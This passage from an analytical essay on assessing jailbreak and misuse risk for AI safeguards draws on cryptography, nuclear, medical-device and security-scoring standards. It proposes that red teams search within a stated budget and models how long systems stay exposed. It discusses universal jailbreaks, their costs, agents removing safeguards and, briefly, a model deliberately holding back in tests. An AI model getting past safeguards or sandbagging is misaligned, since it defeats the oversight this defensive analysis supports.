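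W(N), the average work needed to find the key from N letters of ciphertext, has to be high for the enemy's best method, which the designer may not know. For example, a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. A machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to try them all. But if each test could rule out half the remaining keys, about 88 tests would be enough, and counting how often each letter appears rules out most keys. Shannon warns that many ciphers built to resist every known method later fell to new ones. One remedy he suggests is to design the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem known to take a lot of work.

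Cryptographers who follow this advice don't need to assume that skilled attackers are rare. They state how much computing an attack would take, and the figure is the same whether an amateur or a government runs the computers. For most ciphers in everyday use, nobody has proved that no faster method exists, so an AI model might still find one and prove the cryptographers wrong.

AI safeguards are in a weaker position because they have no key. If the rules of a classifier leak, the developer can't restore its protection by choosing a new random number. Nor does a developer have a proof that jailbreaking its model is as hard as some well-studied mathematical problem. (The parts of the product that do use keys, such as customers' logins, can follow Kerckhoffs's principle in the ordinary way.)

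A developer can still test its safeguards as Kerckhoffs would, by letting the red team see everything about them. AISI came close to this in its tests of GPT-5.6, where experts with inside information found universal jailbreaks in every round. Under Shannon's standard, a developer would judge the safeguards by that result, however long an outsider would need to find a jailbreak. The strongest safeguards tested so far might all fail this standard, so a developer who adopted it would need other reasons to release a model.

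### Nuclear plants and the attacker on paper

Nuclear regulators can write a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant has to be able to stop, since they can't ask it to withstand every conceivable attack. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) treats this description as the basis for choosing and designing security measures. The description covers the attackers' intentions and capabilities, and the agency's method includes computer security as well as physical security.

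Engineers who design physical protection often write the risk as

R = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C

If nobody can estimate P_A, the chance of an attack in a year, engineers can set it to 1, which assumes that an attack will happen. The risk, P_A × (1 − P_E) × C, then becomes (1 − P_E) × C, where P_E is the chance that the protection stops the attack and C is the harm if it succeeds. This expected harm, given an attack, is called the conditional risk.

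Suppose a successful attack on a plant would kill 1,000 people, and the plant's guards reach the attackers in time in 90 per cent of exercises and defeat them in 80 per cent of those. P_E is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, so 28 per cent of attacks get through. Better alarms and more guards would raise both rates to 95 per cent, and P_E to about 90 per cent.

| Protection | Expected deaths a year if P_A is 1 in 1,000 | Expected deaths if the attack happens |
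|---|---|---|
| Present guards | 0.28 | 280 |
| Better alarms and more guards | 0.10 | 98 |

The improvement prevents about 65 per cent of the deaths in both columns, so the owner doesn't need P_A to compare two ways of stopping the same attack. But an owner who relies on the first column can easily decide to change nothing. If the true chance of an attack is one in ten, the figures in that column are a hundred times too low, while those in the last column stay the same.

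The owner can't use conditional risk to choose between spending the money on guards and spending it on flood barriers, because that choice depends on how often attacks and floods happen. An owner who took P_A = 1 as a forecast would spend far too much on guards.

For an AI product, even P_A = 1 can be too optimistic, because it represents one attack and a popular chatbot may face thousands of people trying to misuse it. A universal jailbreak also works for everyone who has it, whereas attackers who defeat the guards at one plant don't gain access to any others. The developer therefore has to include the spread of the exploit in C or count the attacks separately.

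A design basis threat also accepts the risk that somebody more capable than the attackers it describes will come. US rules, for example, don't require a nuclear plant's operator to defend it against an enemy state. Limiting the defense in this way works if the description stays accurate for years, as it may when it lists people, weapons and vehicles. A description of "a novice with the best public model" may be out of date within months. If the developer doesn't update it, setting P_A to 1 gives little protection, because P_E will then be the chance of stopping an attacker who has last year's model.

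### Medical software that is certain to fail

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical software, once told manufacturers, in its 2006 edition, to assume a 100 per cent chance that software would not behave as specified if that malfunction could create a hazard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, quotes the reason given in the standard: there was no agreement on how to determine the probability of software failures with traditional statistics.

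The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Amendment 1* (2015) clarified how manufacturers should classify software by safety. According to the Johner Institute, under the amended standard the probability of failure "shall be assumed to be 1" only for this classification, which determines how strict the development process has to be. When the manufacturer later decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may use a realistic probability. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions, says the 2006 rule was meant the same way.

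The Johner Institute gives a good reason for this limit. If a manufacturer had to assume that a program always displays the wrong medicine, it could hardly ever call the risk acceptable, and a single successful test would show that the assumption is false. The institute thinks a manufacturer can assume that new software fails at most once in 100 uses if it is well developed and thoroughly tested.

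A second edition of IEC 62304 is still in draft, and the Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that it may not appear until 2029. *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, by Kaestner and Furlong, describes a change to the assumption. Kaestner helps to write the standard but was not speaking for the IEC. Under the draft, the manufacturer assumes that the software certainly contains defects, but may rate a failure as less likely if it can justify this. If it can't put a number on the chance that a defect leads to a failure, it should assume the highest level.

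The distinction makes sense for accidents, because a defect does no harm until somebody happens to trigger it, but an attacker looks for the trigger. An AI developer could copy the first part of the rule and assume that every safeguard has a jailbreak. But it would probably justify a low chance of failure by arguing that hardly anyone can find the jailbreak, and a capable model may make that false by finding it for them.

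The draft also adds planning requirements and guidance for AI, but these cover AI as part of the medical software, not as an attacker.

### What a hired hacker's success means

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats deliberate attacks on medical devices separately from accidents. In guidance from February 2026, the FDA says it isn't possible to quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling. It instead asks manufacturers to assess exploitability, meaning how easily someone could exploit a weakness. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or argue for a lower rating with reasons that hold for the device's whole life.

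The guidance also states that if a hired tester can exploit a weakness, attackers will probably become better able to do so as the device gets older. The developer in the opening example concluded nearly the opposite, because it was reassured that its specialist had needed four months of skilled work to succeed. An FDA reviewer would more likely treat that success as an early warning.

Under this approach, manufacturers should design out any weakness listed in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, because attackers are already using those weaknesses. But a device gets no credit for having no recorded attacks. The FDA also gives the example of a manufacturer that assumes hospital networks are hostile, with an attacker who can change, delete or repeat any message. As in Kerckhoffs's principle, the designer assumes the attacker has an advantage instead of estimating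 how many attackers have it.

The FDA's guidance is the closest fit to AI among these rules, although it isn't binding. The main difference is how quickly the maker can repair a weakness. A medical device may stay in use for years and be hard to fix once sold. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards within hours, so it doesn't have to plan for how exploitable a single unchanged version will be over many years. A company that lets people download its model can't recall the copies, and should plan much as the FDA recommends.

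The FDA's approach does not require an estimate of how often attacks happen, but assessing exploitability still requires someone to judge how hard an attack is, which depends on the attacker's skill. For this assessment, the guidance refers to the agency's 2016 advice on devices already in use. That advice considers the likelihood of an exploit, its effect on the device and the severity of the harm to patients, and suggests that manufacturers use a scoring system such as CVSS.

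### Points for difficulty

CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, measures difficulty mainly by the circumstances of an attack. In version 3.1, the rater multiplies four numbers to get an exploitability score. A flaw that attackers can reach over the internet gets 0.85 for access, while one that requires physical access to the machine gets 0.20, which cuts the score by 76 per cent. Low attack complexity gets 0.77 and high complexity gets 0.44, which cuts the score by 43 per cent.

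Raters using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) assume that the attacker already has advanced knowledge of the target, so a flaw doesn't get a lower score just because few people understand the target. In version 4.0, released in 2023, high attack complexity means that the attacker has to get round built-in defences or obtain a secret specific to the target. A model may well be able to get round the defences. It can't guess a well-chosen secret, but it might find one that somebody has left exposed.

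Version 4.0 also lets raters lower the score if nobody has reported an attack or published an exploit. If they have no reliable information, they assume by default that attacks are happening. That default is sensible, but a score lowered because no exploit is public may be too low once someone asks a capable model to write one.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, grades the attacker's skill. Evaluators calculate "attack potential" by adding points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment an attack requires. In version 3.1 of the evaluation manual, a total of up to 9 is basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high.

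The table applies these points to two invented attacks. One is the specialist's jailbreak from the opening example. The other targets a security device and requires custom-built equipment and 100 copies of the device.

| Factor | Jailbreak by a specialist | Jailbreak by a novice with a model | Device attack by an expert | Device attack by a technician with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Four months: 13 | One day: 0 | One month: 4 | One week: 1 |
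| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Custom-built: 7 | Custom-built: 7 |
| Total | 19 (moderate) | 0 (basic) | 27 (beyond high) | 21 (high) |

The jailbreak loses all its points because its difficulty came entirely from time and expertise. The device attack keeps 21 of its 27, since the model can't supply the devices or build the equipment, and somebody still needs the manual skill to carry it out. Even this smaller drop matters, because the device could pass the scheme's most demanding vulnerability assessment if its easiest attack scored 27, but not if it scored 21. Certificates usually last five years, which is long enough for better models to make the rating wrong.

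Laboratories that test smart cards give separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it. Separate scores would suit universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale similarly separates discoverability from ease of weaponization.

### Thieves in five tiers

The research organisation RAND (2024) graded attackers in a study of how to stop people stealing a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

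RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and sorted attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity", the highest being well-resourced operations by states. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights and rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each tier. Each rating is for a single operation by the most capable attacker in the tier against an average technology company with ordinary security.

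The tiers determine which protections a company needs. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the lowest three tiers of attackers but feasible for at least one of the top two. A company that only wants to keep out the lowest three can therefore leave out the measures aimed at those eight. The company accepts this risk because the attacks require rare skill, but it at least knows which attackers it has decided not to stop.

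The researchers didn't base the ratings on known attacks alone. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also warns against judging security by what an attack would cost from scratch. A state that has already built its tools pays much less for the next attack, and so does anyone who uses an AI attacker, since somebody else has paid to train the model.

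RAND's tiers work less well for an attacker who has a capable model. They combine funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access into one scale, and each tier includes all the capacities of the tiers below it. A person with a strong model and little money might have the hacking skill of a high tier but the access of the lowest, so no tier describes them.

The list of 38 methods is more useful here, because a company can check which ones a model makes easier. Fifteen are conventional digital attacks, such as exploiting unknown software flaws or cracking passwords, and a model could help most with these. Seven require physical access, from planting a small device to a military takeover. Another five work through people, such as bribing someone or getting an accomplice hired. A model could write a convincing job application for the accomplice, but the attacker would still need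 money for a bribe.

RAND's ratings describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND said then that the feasibility of some methods might change substantially. CVSS 4.0 and version 3.1 of the Common Criteria manual are older. A company that uses any of the three today has to work out for itself what a model adds to an attacker's abilities.

| What an attack may require | Graded by | Can a model supply it? |
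|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Common Criteria, RAND | Yes, up to the model's own ability, but not manual skill |
| Working time and staff | Common Criteria, RAND | Largely, because many copies can work at once |
| Knowledge of the target | Common Criteria | What is public or can be learned by testing, but not confidential designs |
| Getting round built-in defences | CVSS | Often |
| A password or secret key | CVSS | Only if somebody has exposed it or the system leaks it |
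| Physical access | Common Criteria, CVSS, RAND | No |
| Special hardware or money for bribes | Common Criteria, RAND | No |

A company can still reasonably assume that few attackers have physical access or special hardware. This helps little against jailbreaks, since anyone with a laptop and a subscription can attack a public chatbot. The attacker may also already have digital access if it is an AI agent working inside the company, as OpenAI's agents were.

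## What assumption should replace the rarity of skilled attackers?

An attacker who relies on a model for skill still has to pay to run it. Instead of assuming that skilled attackers are rare, a developer can therefore assume that somebody will find and share any exploit that the strongest AI available to attackers could find within a stated search budget.

This assumption concerns only p, the chance that a person who wants an exploit has one. The developer may still argue that few people want to do harm (N), or that a jailbreak rarely leads to harm (q), but each claim needs its own evidence.

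### Filling in the terms

The strongest AI available to attackers is the one that finds the most exploits, which may not be the one with the best exam scores. It could be a downloadable model that someone has modified to stop refusing requests, or a commercial model that fails to distinguish an attack from ordinary testing. Once the developer releases its product, attackers can also use that product to look for weaknesses in it.

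The search should have at least the access of a paying customer, including the ability to automate requests and hold as many conversations as the budget allows. It should also start with a description of the safeguards, since a description can leak and the developer can't replace a design as easily as a password. Letting the search read the safety monitor's reasoning too, as in AISI's tests of GPT-5.6, adds a safety margin. If the attacker could be an AI agent inside the company, the search needs access to whatever the agent can reach during its work.

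Money is the most convenient unit for the budget, because attackers can turn it into computing, accounts or working hours. For example, Timm and colleagues model an attacker who tries each combination of techniques on eight requests, keeps those that succeed on at least half, and tests them on about a hundred more. On Grok 4.5, this attacker would spend $102 on average to find a universal jailbreak for chemical harm. An attacker who skipped the eight-request check would spend $719.

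For biological harm, the researchers found no universal jailbreak of the same model. They could say with 95 per cent confidence only that, if one exists, finding it this way would cost at least $14,200. A budget therefore has to specify the type of harm and the search method as well as the amount. The $14,200 bound also applies to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five areas. It is a low bound, since the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues may have almost $30,000.

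Because people who find exploits may share them, the assumed attack budget should match that of the biggest spender who might publish one, not that of a typical criminal. That spender could be a researcher with no bad intentions or a group that pools its results. If 1,000 hobbyists spend $200 each and share what they learn, their combined budget is $200,000.

To show that attackers would probably fail, the developer has to spend far more than they would. Suppose every dollar spent on search has the same small chance of finding an exploit. An attacker with budget B then has at most a 5 per cent chance of success if the average cost of finding an exploit is at least 19.5 × B. To be 95 per cent confident that the average is that high, the developer has to spend three times that amount, or about 58 × B, without finding an exploit. If the attacker's budget is $30,000, the developer has to spend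 about $1.75 million.

A leading developer can afford that. OpenAI spent about as much on its automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, assuming a price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. But AISI's experts still got past the safeguards, so a large budget doesn't guarantee an effective search.

The search should begin with everything an attacker could already know. This includes published methods, jailbreaks for sale, and every exploit that has worked on the product or its predecessors, even those the developer has since fixed. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. The developer can include these in the search's starting material.

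A result also needs an expiry date and a margin for progress before that date. If the cost of a given search halves every four months, a test whose result has to last eight months needs four times the budget. This margin covers gradual progress, but not the sudden jump that a new model can bring. A leading developer can prepare for a jump by testing with an unreleased model, but a smaller company can at best use the strongest model on the market.

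The red team's model may therefore be weaker than the attackers' next one. A developer can at least test its model by planting weaknesses that human experts found in the past and counting how many the model finds. This test would also help catch a model that holds back, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra doing. It wouldn't show whether the model could find an unfamiliar kind of weakness, so the developer still needs human experts in the search.

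### Four alternatives

The most pessimistic alternative is to assume that every safeguard fails. This assumption can't become too optimistic as models improve, but it means a developer can release a model only if it would be safe with no safeguards. It also gives the developer no reason to improve a safeguard, because a jailbreak that costs $58 counts the same as one that costs $1 million.

A developer could instead assume, as nuclear regulators do, that an attack is certain but the attacker's skill is limited. The search budget is similar, but it describes attackers by what their money buys, so the description changes when a better or cheaper model comes out. A description such as "a novice with a science degree" stays the same even as the novice's abilities grow.

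Another option is to keep estimating likelihood but with wider error bars. In the earlier example with a cubic success curve, the estimate was one death a year if evasion was slow and 751 if a model made it easy. An honest range would include both. If the developer's limit is 100 deaths, that range extends from well below the limit to well above it, so the developer can't use it to decide whether to release the model.

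The last alternative is to ignore likelihood and accept a risk only if the developer can limit the harm. Clymer and colleagues mention arguments of this type, in which AI makes society more robust, for example by finding and fixing flaws in critical infrastructure. Such measures help regardless of who attacks. But an AI developer doesn't run the power stations or hospitals, and nobody can promise an upper limit on the deaths from an engineered pandemic. Limiting harm can therefore strengthen a safety case but seldom replace the rest of it.

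| Assumption | Can evidence refute it? | Does it survive better models? | Does it ever permit release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every safeguard fails | No | Yes | Only if the model is safe without safeguards |
| Attack is certain, skill is limited | Yes, but perhaps only after a real attack | Only if someone keeps updating the skill | Yes |
| Likelihood with wider error bars | Hardly, if the range is wide | Only if the range was wide enough | Depends on which end of the range counts |
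| Only the harm matters | Yes, where the developer can test the limit | Mostly | Yes, for harms with an upper limit |
| Search budget | Mostly, by repeating the search | Only with new tests | Yes, until the result expires |

A developer who sets the search budget at $2 million is still assuming that nobody who would misuse or publish an exploit will spend more, and a hostile state might. But this assumption is easier to keep up to date than one about attackers' skill. A new model finds more for the same money, and the developer can measure how much more by repeating the search with it.

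### Could anything prove the assumption wrong?

Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it will stay secure. Nobody can therefore refute a claim that a system is insecure or that some protection is necessary. Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but this doesn't refute the claim that someone will eventually guess it.

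As a result, people can use new evidence to add protections but never to remove them. If they treat each piece of security advice as necessary, they may be unable to follow all of it. Herley cites a calculation that remembering a different strong password for each of 100 accounts is equivalent to memorising 1,362 digits of pi.

Herley notes that a successful attack can refute an assumption about what attackers can't do, but nothing can refute an assumption about what they can do. "Somebody will find and share it" is of the second type. The assumption that every safeguard fails can't be refuted either, and the search budget assumption has this fault in part.

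Herley recommends stating the conditions under which a claim should make a visible difference. He gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition too vague to test. A named model with $200,000 and a deadline is much less vague. Suppose a red team finds an exploit and keeps it secret while ten other teams search independently with the full budget. If none of them finds it, the assumption was probably too pessimistic for exploits of that type.

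It is harder to test whether people share exploits. The developer could search its logs for outsiders trying exploits that it has fixed but never disclosed. If such attempts are rare, few people are finding those exploits or passing them on.

The search budget can also help the developer decide which protections to remove, since each one gets in the way of legitimate users. A filter that wrongly blocks one in 200 harmless requests will block 50,000 a day if users send ten million. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations could raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. To check whether the filter is worth keeping, the developer can switch it off in a test and repeat the search. If finding exploits takes just as large a budget without the filter, it is a candidate for removal.

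One such test isn't enough if the filter is a backup. Herley compares backups to lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. The developer therefore has to repeat the search with the main safeguard switched off as well.

### The misuse safety case, claim by claim

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues needs few new parts. The table shows its main claims, what each would become under the search budget, and which events would require a new test.

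| Claim | Original version | New version | What forces a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Expected yearly harm is below T | The same, with a separate limit on many successes at once | A large rise in the number of users |
| C1 | Only one route to harm matters, through novices | No other route adds serious harm, even for users with the strongest public model | A public model that supplies a missing step on another route |
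| C2.1 | The developer corrects a problem within a month of identifying it | The developer notices and closes a shared exploit within a stated number of hours | A drill or real incident that takes longer |
| C2.2.1.2 | Test requests represent what users would ask | They include what a strong model would ask on a novice's behalf | A model that plans the project differently |
| C2.2.1.4 | Red-teamers are more competent than novices | A search with the stated model, access, knowledge and budget finds no exploit that is still open | A stronger open-weight model, a new published method or a large fall in prices |
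| C2.2.1.5 | The assistant behaves in tests as it does in use | The same, and the attacking model isn't holding back | A search that misses planted weaknesses |
| C2.2.2 | Bans cost attackers a known amount of time | Bans cost attackers a known amount of money per account | Weaker identity checks or cheaper accounts for sale |
| C2.2.3 | The uplift model overestimates risk if anything | The same, with every attempt using the shared exploit while it is open | Evidence that novices can use answers faster |
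| C2.2.4 | The risk forecast covers a sudden failure of the safeguards | The harm possible before a repair stays below T | A model that speeds up the steps after the jailbreak |
| C3 | No outsider is likely to be able and motivated to remove the safeguards | Neither an outsider nor an AI agent can remove them within the budget | A more capable agent, or one with new permissions |

Claim C2.2.1.4 changes the most. Its original evidence describes the people who searched. The new version needs a record of the search itself, including the model, the money spent, the exploits found and the share of planted weaknesses that the search missed.

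C2.1 now needs evidence too, because the original supports it only with the developer's own policy. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release. For cases where jailbreaks are rare, they also describe testing repairs by making several edited versions of one jailbreak and giving each to a different red-teamer. The developer then learns whether its patch stops the variants or only the original jailbreak.

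Events outside the developer's control would trigger some of the new tests. Suppose another company releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and it is better at finding exploits than the model in the safety case. From that day, C2.2.1.4 has no support. If repeating the search takes three days, the developer has to decide beforehand whether to restrict the riskiest functions during that time or accept the exposure.

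The European Commission's code of practice would allow such a rule. Signatories carry out lighter evaluations at "trigger points", which they can define by time, computing power, user access and other conditions. The code's examples don't include a competitor's release, but the list isn't exhaustive. A developer could rerun a small part of the search whenever a strong model appears, and the whole search if that part finds something.

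### How long is the system exposed?

Under the new safety case, a developer can release a system even if attackers will occasionally find an exploit, provided the developer closes it quickly enough. By the earlier formula, the system is exposed for d/(L + d) of the time, where L is the time taken to find the next exploit and d is the time taken to patch it. If finding the exploit takes ten days and patching it takes two, the system is exposed about 17 per cent of the time. If a better model finds the exploit in one day and patching still takes two, that rises to about 67 per cent.

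This formula assumes that attackers stop searching while they have a working exploit. If they keep searching, they can have several working exploits at once. If they find exploits at random, once every L days on average, they have at least one working exploit for a fraction 1 − e^(−d/L) of the time.

| Time to find an exploit | Exposed if the search pauses | Exposed if the search continues | Patch time needed for 1% exposure |
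|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 17% | 18% | 2.4 hours |
| 1 day | 67% | 86% | 14 minutes |

If 1,000 people each make one attempt at a random time during the year, 17 per cent exposure gives about 170 of them a working exploit. If one in ten of those causes harm, there are about 17 harmful events. At 67 per cent exposure, there are about 67. The patch time has to include the time taken to notice the exploit. If the developer patches within two days of noticing an exploit but takes ten days to notice it, the exposure in the first row rises from 17 to 55 per cent.

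A developer should calculate the harm both if the finder shares the exploit and if they keep it secret, then use the higher figure, because either can be worse. Suppose 1,000 people would have a shared exploit for two days before the developer fixed it, while one person could keep it secret for 300 days. Sharing gives 2,000 person-days of use and secrecy gives 300, so sharing is much worse for quick crimes. But for a project that takes months of back-and-forth with the model, two days may help nobody, while 300 days may be enough.

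The formula also assumes that each repair leaves the next exploit as easy to find as the last. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows how much a developer gains by repairing whole families of attacks. Suppose a product has 1,000 jailbreaks in ten families of 100, and each round of testing turns up one of the 1,000 at random. Fixing them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average if each patch stops only the jailbreak found, but about 29 if each patch stops the whole family.

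Their proof requires that testing always has some chance of finding each remaining attack, that patches work, and that later updates don't undo them. The last condition may fail, because further training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks that every update must block, and harmless requests that it must let through. Without the harmless requests, an update that blocked everything would pass the test.

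As a product gains new abilities, such as longer conversations, it also becomes open to new attacks. Even if the developer eventually fixes each one, there may be an unfixed attack at any given time. A long record of fixes is therefore not enough to show that the system is safe today.

### When faster discovery and repair deter attackers

Attackers may not bother to search if they expect the developer to find or fix the weakness first. Majumdar and Chavan study this with a Stackelberg model, in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds after seeing the defender's choices. The defender chooses how fast to find weaknesses (a rate m) and how fast to repair them after a break-in (a rate μ). The attacker chooses how much effort, a, to put into searching.

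If each unit of effort finds the weakness at rate r, the attacker finds it before the defender with probability ra/(ra + m). The exploit then works for 1/μ days on average and earns v a day. Each unit of effort costs c, which the attacker pays in advance, so the expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The first small unit of effort brings in about vr/(mμ) and costs c. Every further unit brings in less, so if the first doesn't pay, none will. The attacker therefore stays away if

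m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Suppose an exploit earns $1,000 a day, and an AI agent that would need 100 days to find it costs $100. The right-hand side is then 0.1. A defender who takes an average of five days to find the weakness (m = 0.2) and two days to repair a break-in (μ = 0.5) just reaches this value. The agent would find the weakness first about 5 per cent of the time and then earn $2,000, so it would earn about $100 on average, which only covers its cost.

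The table shows what happens as the attackers' model improves. When an attack is worthwhile, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(mμc/(vr)).

| Attacker's agent | Defender finds the weakness in | Repair after a break-in | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 days | 2 days | 0% |
| Searches ten times as fast | 5 days | 2 days | 68% |
| Searches ten times as fast | 12 hours | 2 days | 0% |
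| Ten times as fast at a tenth of the price | 12 hours | 2 days | 68% |
| Ten times as fast at a tenth of the price | 12 hours | 4.8 hours | 0% |

If a model lets an attacker search for vulnerabilities ten times as fast, a defender with the same model can cancel out that advantage by searching ten times as fast too. But if attacks also become cheaper, faster discovery may not be enough, and the defender has to speed up repairs as well.

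Deterrence may also cost the defender more than it saves. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples with cheap attacks, the defender does best by letting attacks continue, and spends more on repair and less on discovery than a defender who can't speed up repairs. The chance of a break-in is 58 per cent either way, but the average time under attack falls from 0.58 to 0.25 units. A developer that counts only break-ins would miss this improvement. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so a real company can't use them to decide how much to spend.

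The model applies only to attackers who weigh the downsides of an attack against its gains. Someone who wants to start a pandemic may value success so highly that no realistic rate of repair would deter them. For OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, c was effectively zero, so no finite m and μ could satisfy the condition.

### Do defenders gain as much from the same models?

The table's third row suggests that attackers and defenders who get the same model stay level. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models ordinary software and finds that defenders are at a disadvantage. In its model, an attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Full installation takes about nine weeks, however good the defender's AI is.

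When both sides move from GPT-4o to Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview, the modelled frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defenders' overall result hardly changes. If the defenders have Mythos Preview while attackers still have the older Claude Opus 4.6, the frequency is 0.26 and the damage is much lower. The best head start for defenders in the main example is 24 weeks.

Landolt and colleagues estimated each AI model's abilities using five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the numbers. The result is also less worrying for a company that repairs safeguards on its own servers, because it doesn't have to wait for users to install anything. Such a company gets a head start on attackers if it tests its safeguards with a new model before releasing that model. Software that a jailbroken model attacks doesn't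 have this advantage, and neither does a model that people have already downloaded.

### Where likelihood still belongs

Developers still need estimates of likelihood to decide what to fix first. Suppose a search finds two exploits and the engineers can fix only one today. The first helps with scams, and 2,000 people a day would each use it to steal $100. The second helps with sabotage that would cost $500 million, but the developer expects only one successful use in 1,000 days. The expected loss is $200,000 a day from the first and $500,000 a day from the second, so the engineers should fix the second today.

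The estimate of one success in 1,000 days could easily be wrong. If the true figure is one in 3,000, the engineers should have started with the scams, but the mistake delays that work by only a day. In a release decision, the same kind of mistake could leave an exploit open for a year.

Likelihood also helps a developer choose which harms to search for and how large the search budget should be, since both depend on what attackers are likely to want and spend. Herley also considers probabilities very useful in practice when they realistically account for attackers' abilities, knowledge and costs. But once a search within the budget finds an exploit, a low estimate of how many people would use it isn't a reason to leave it open.
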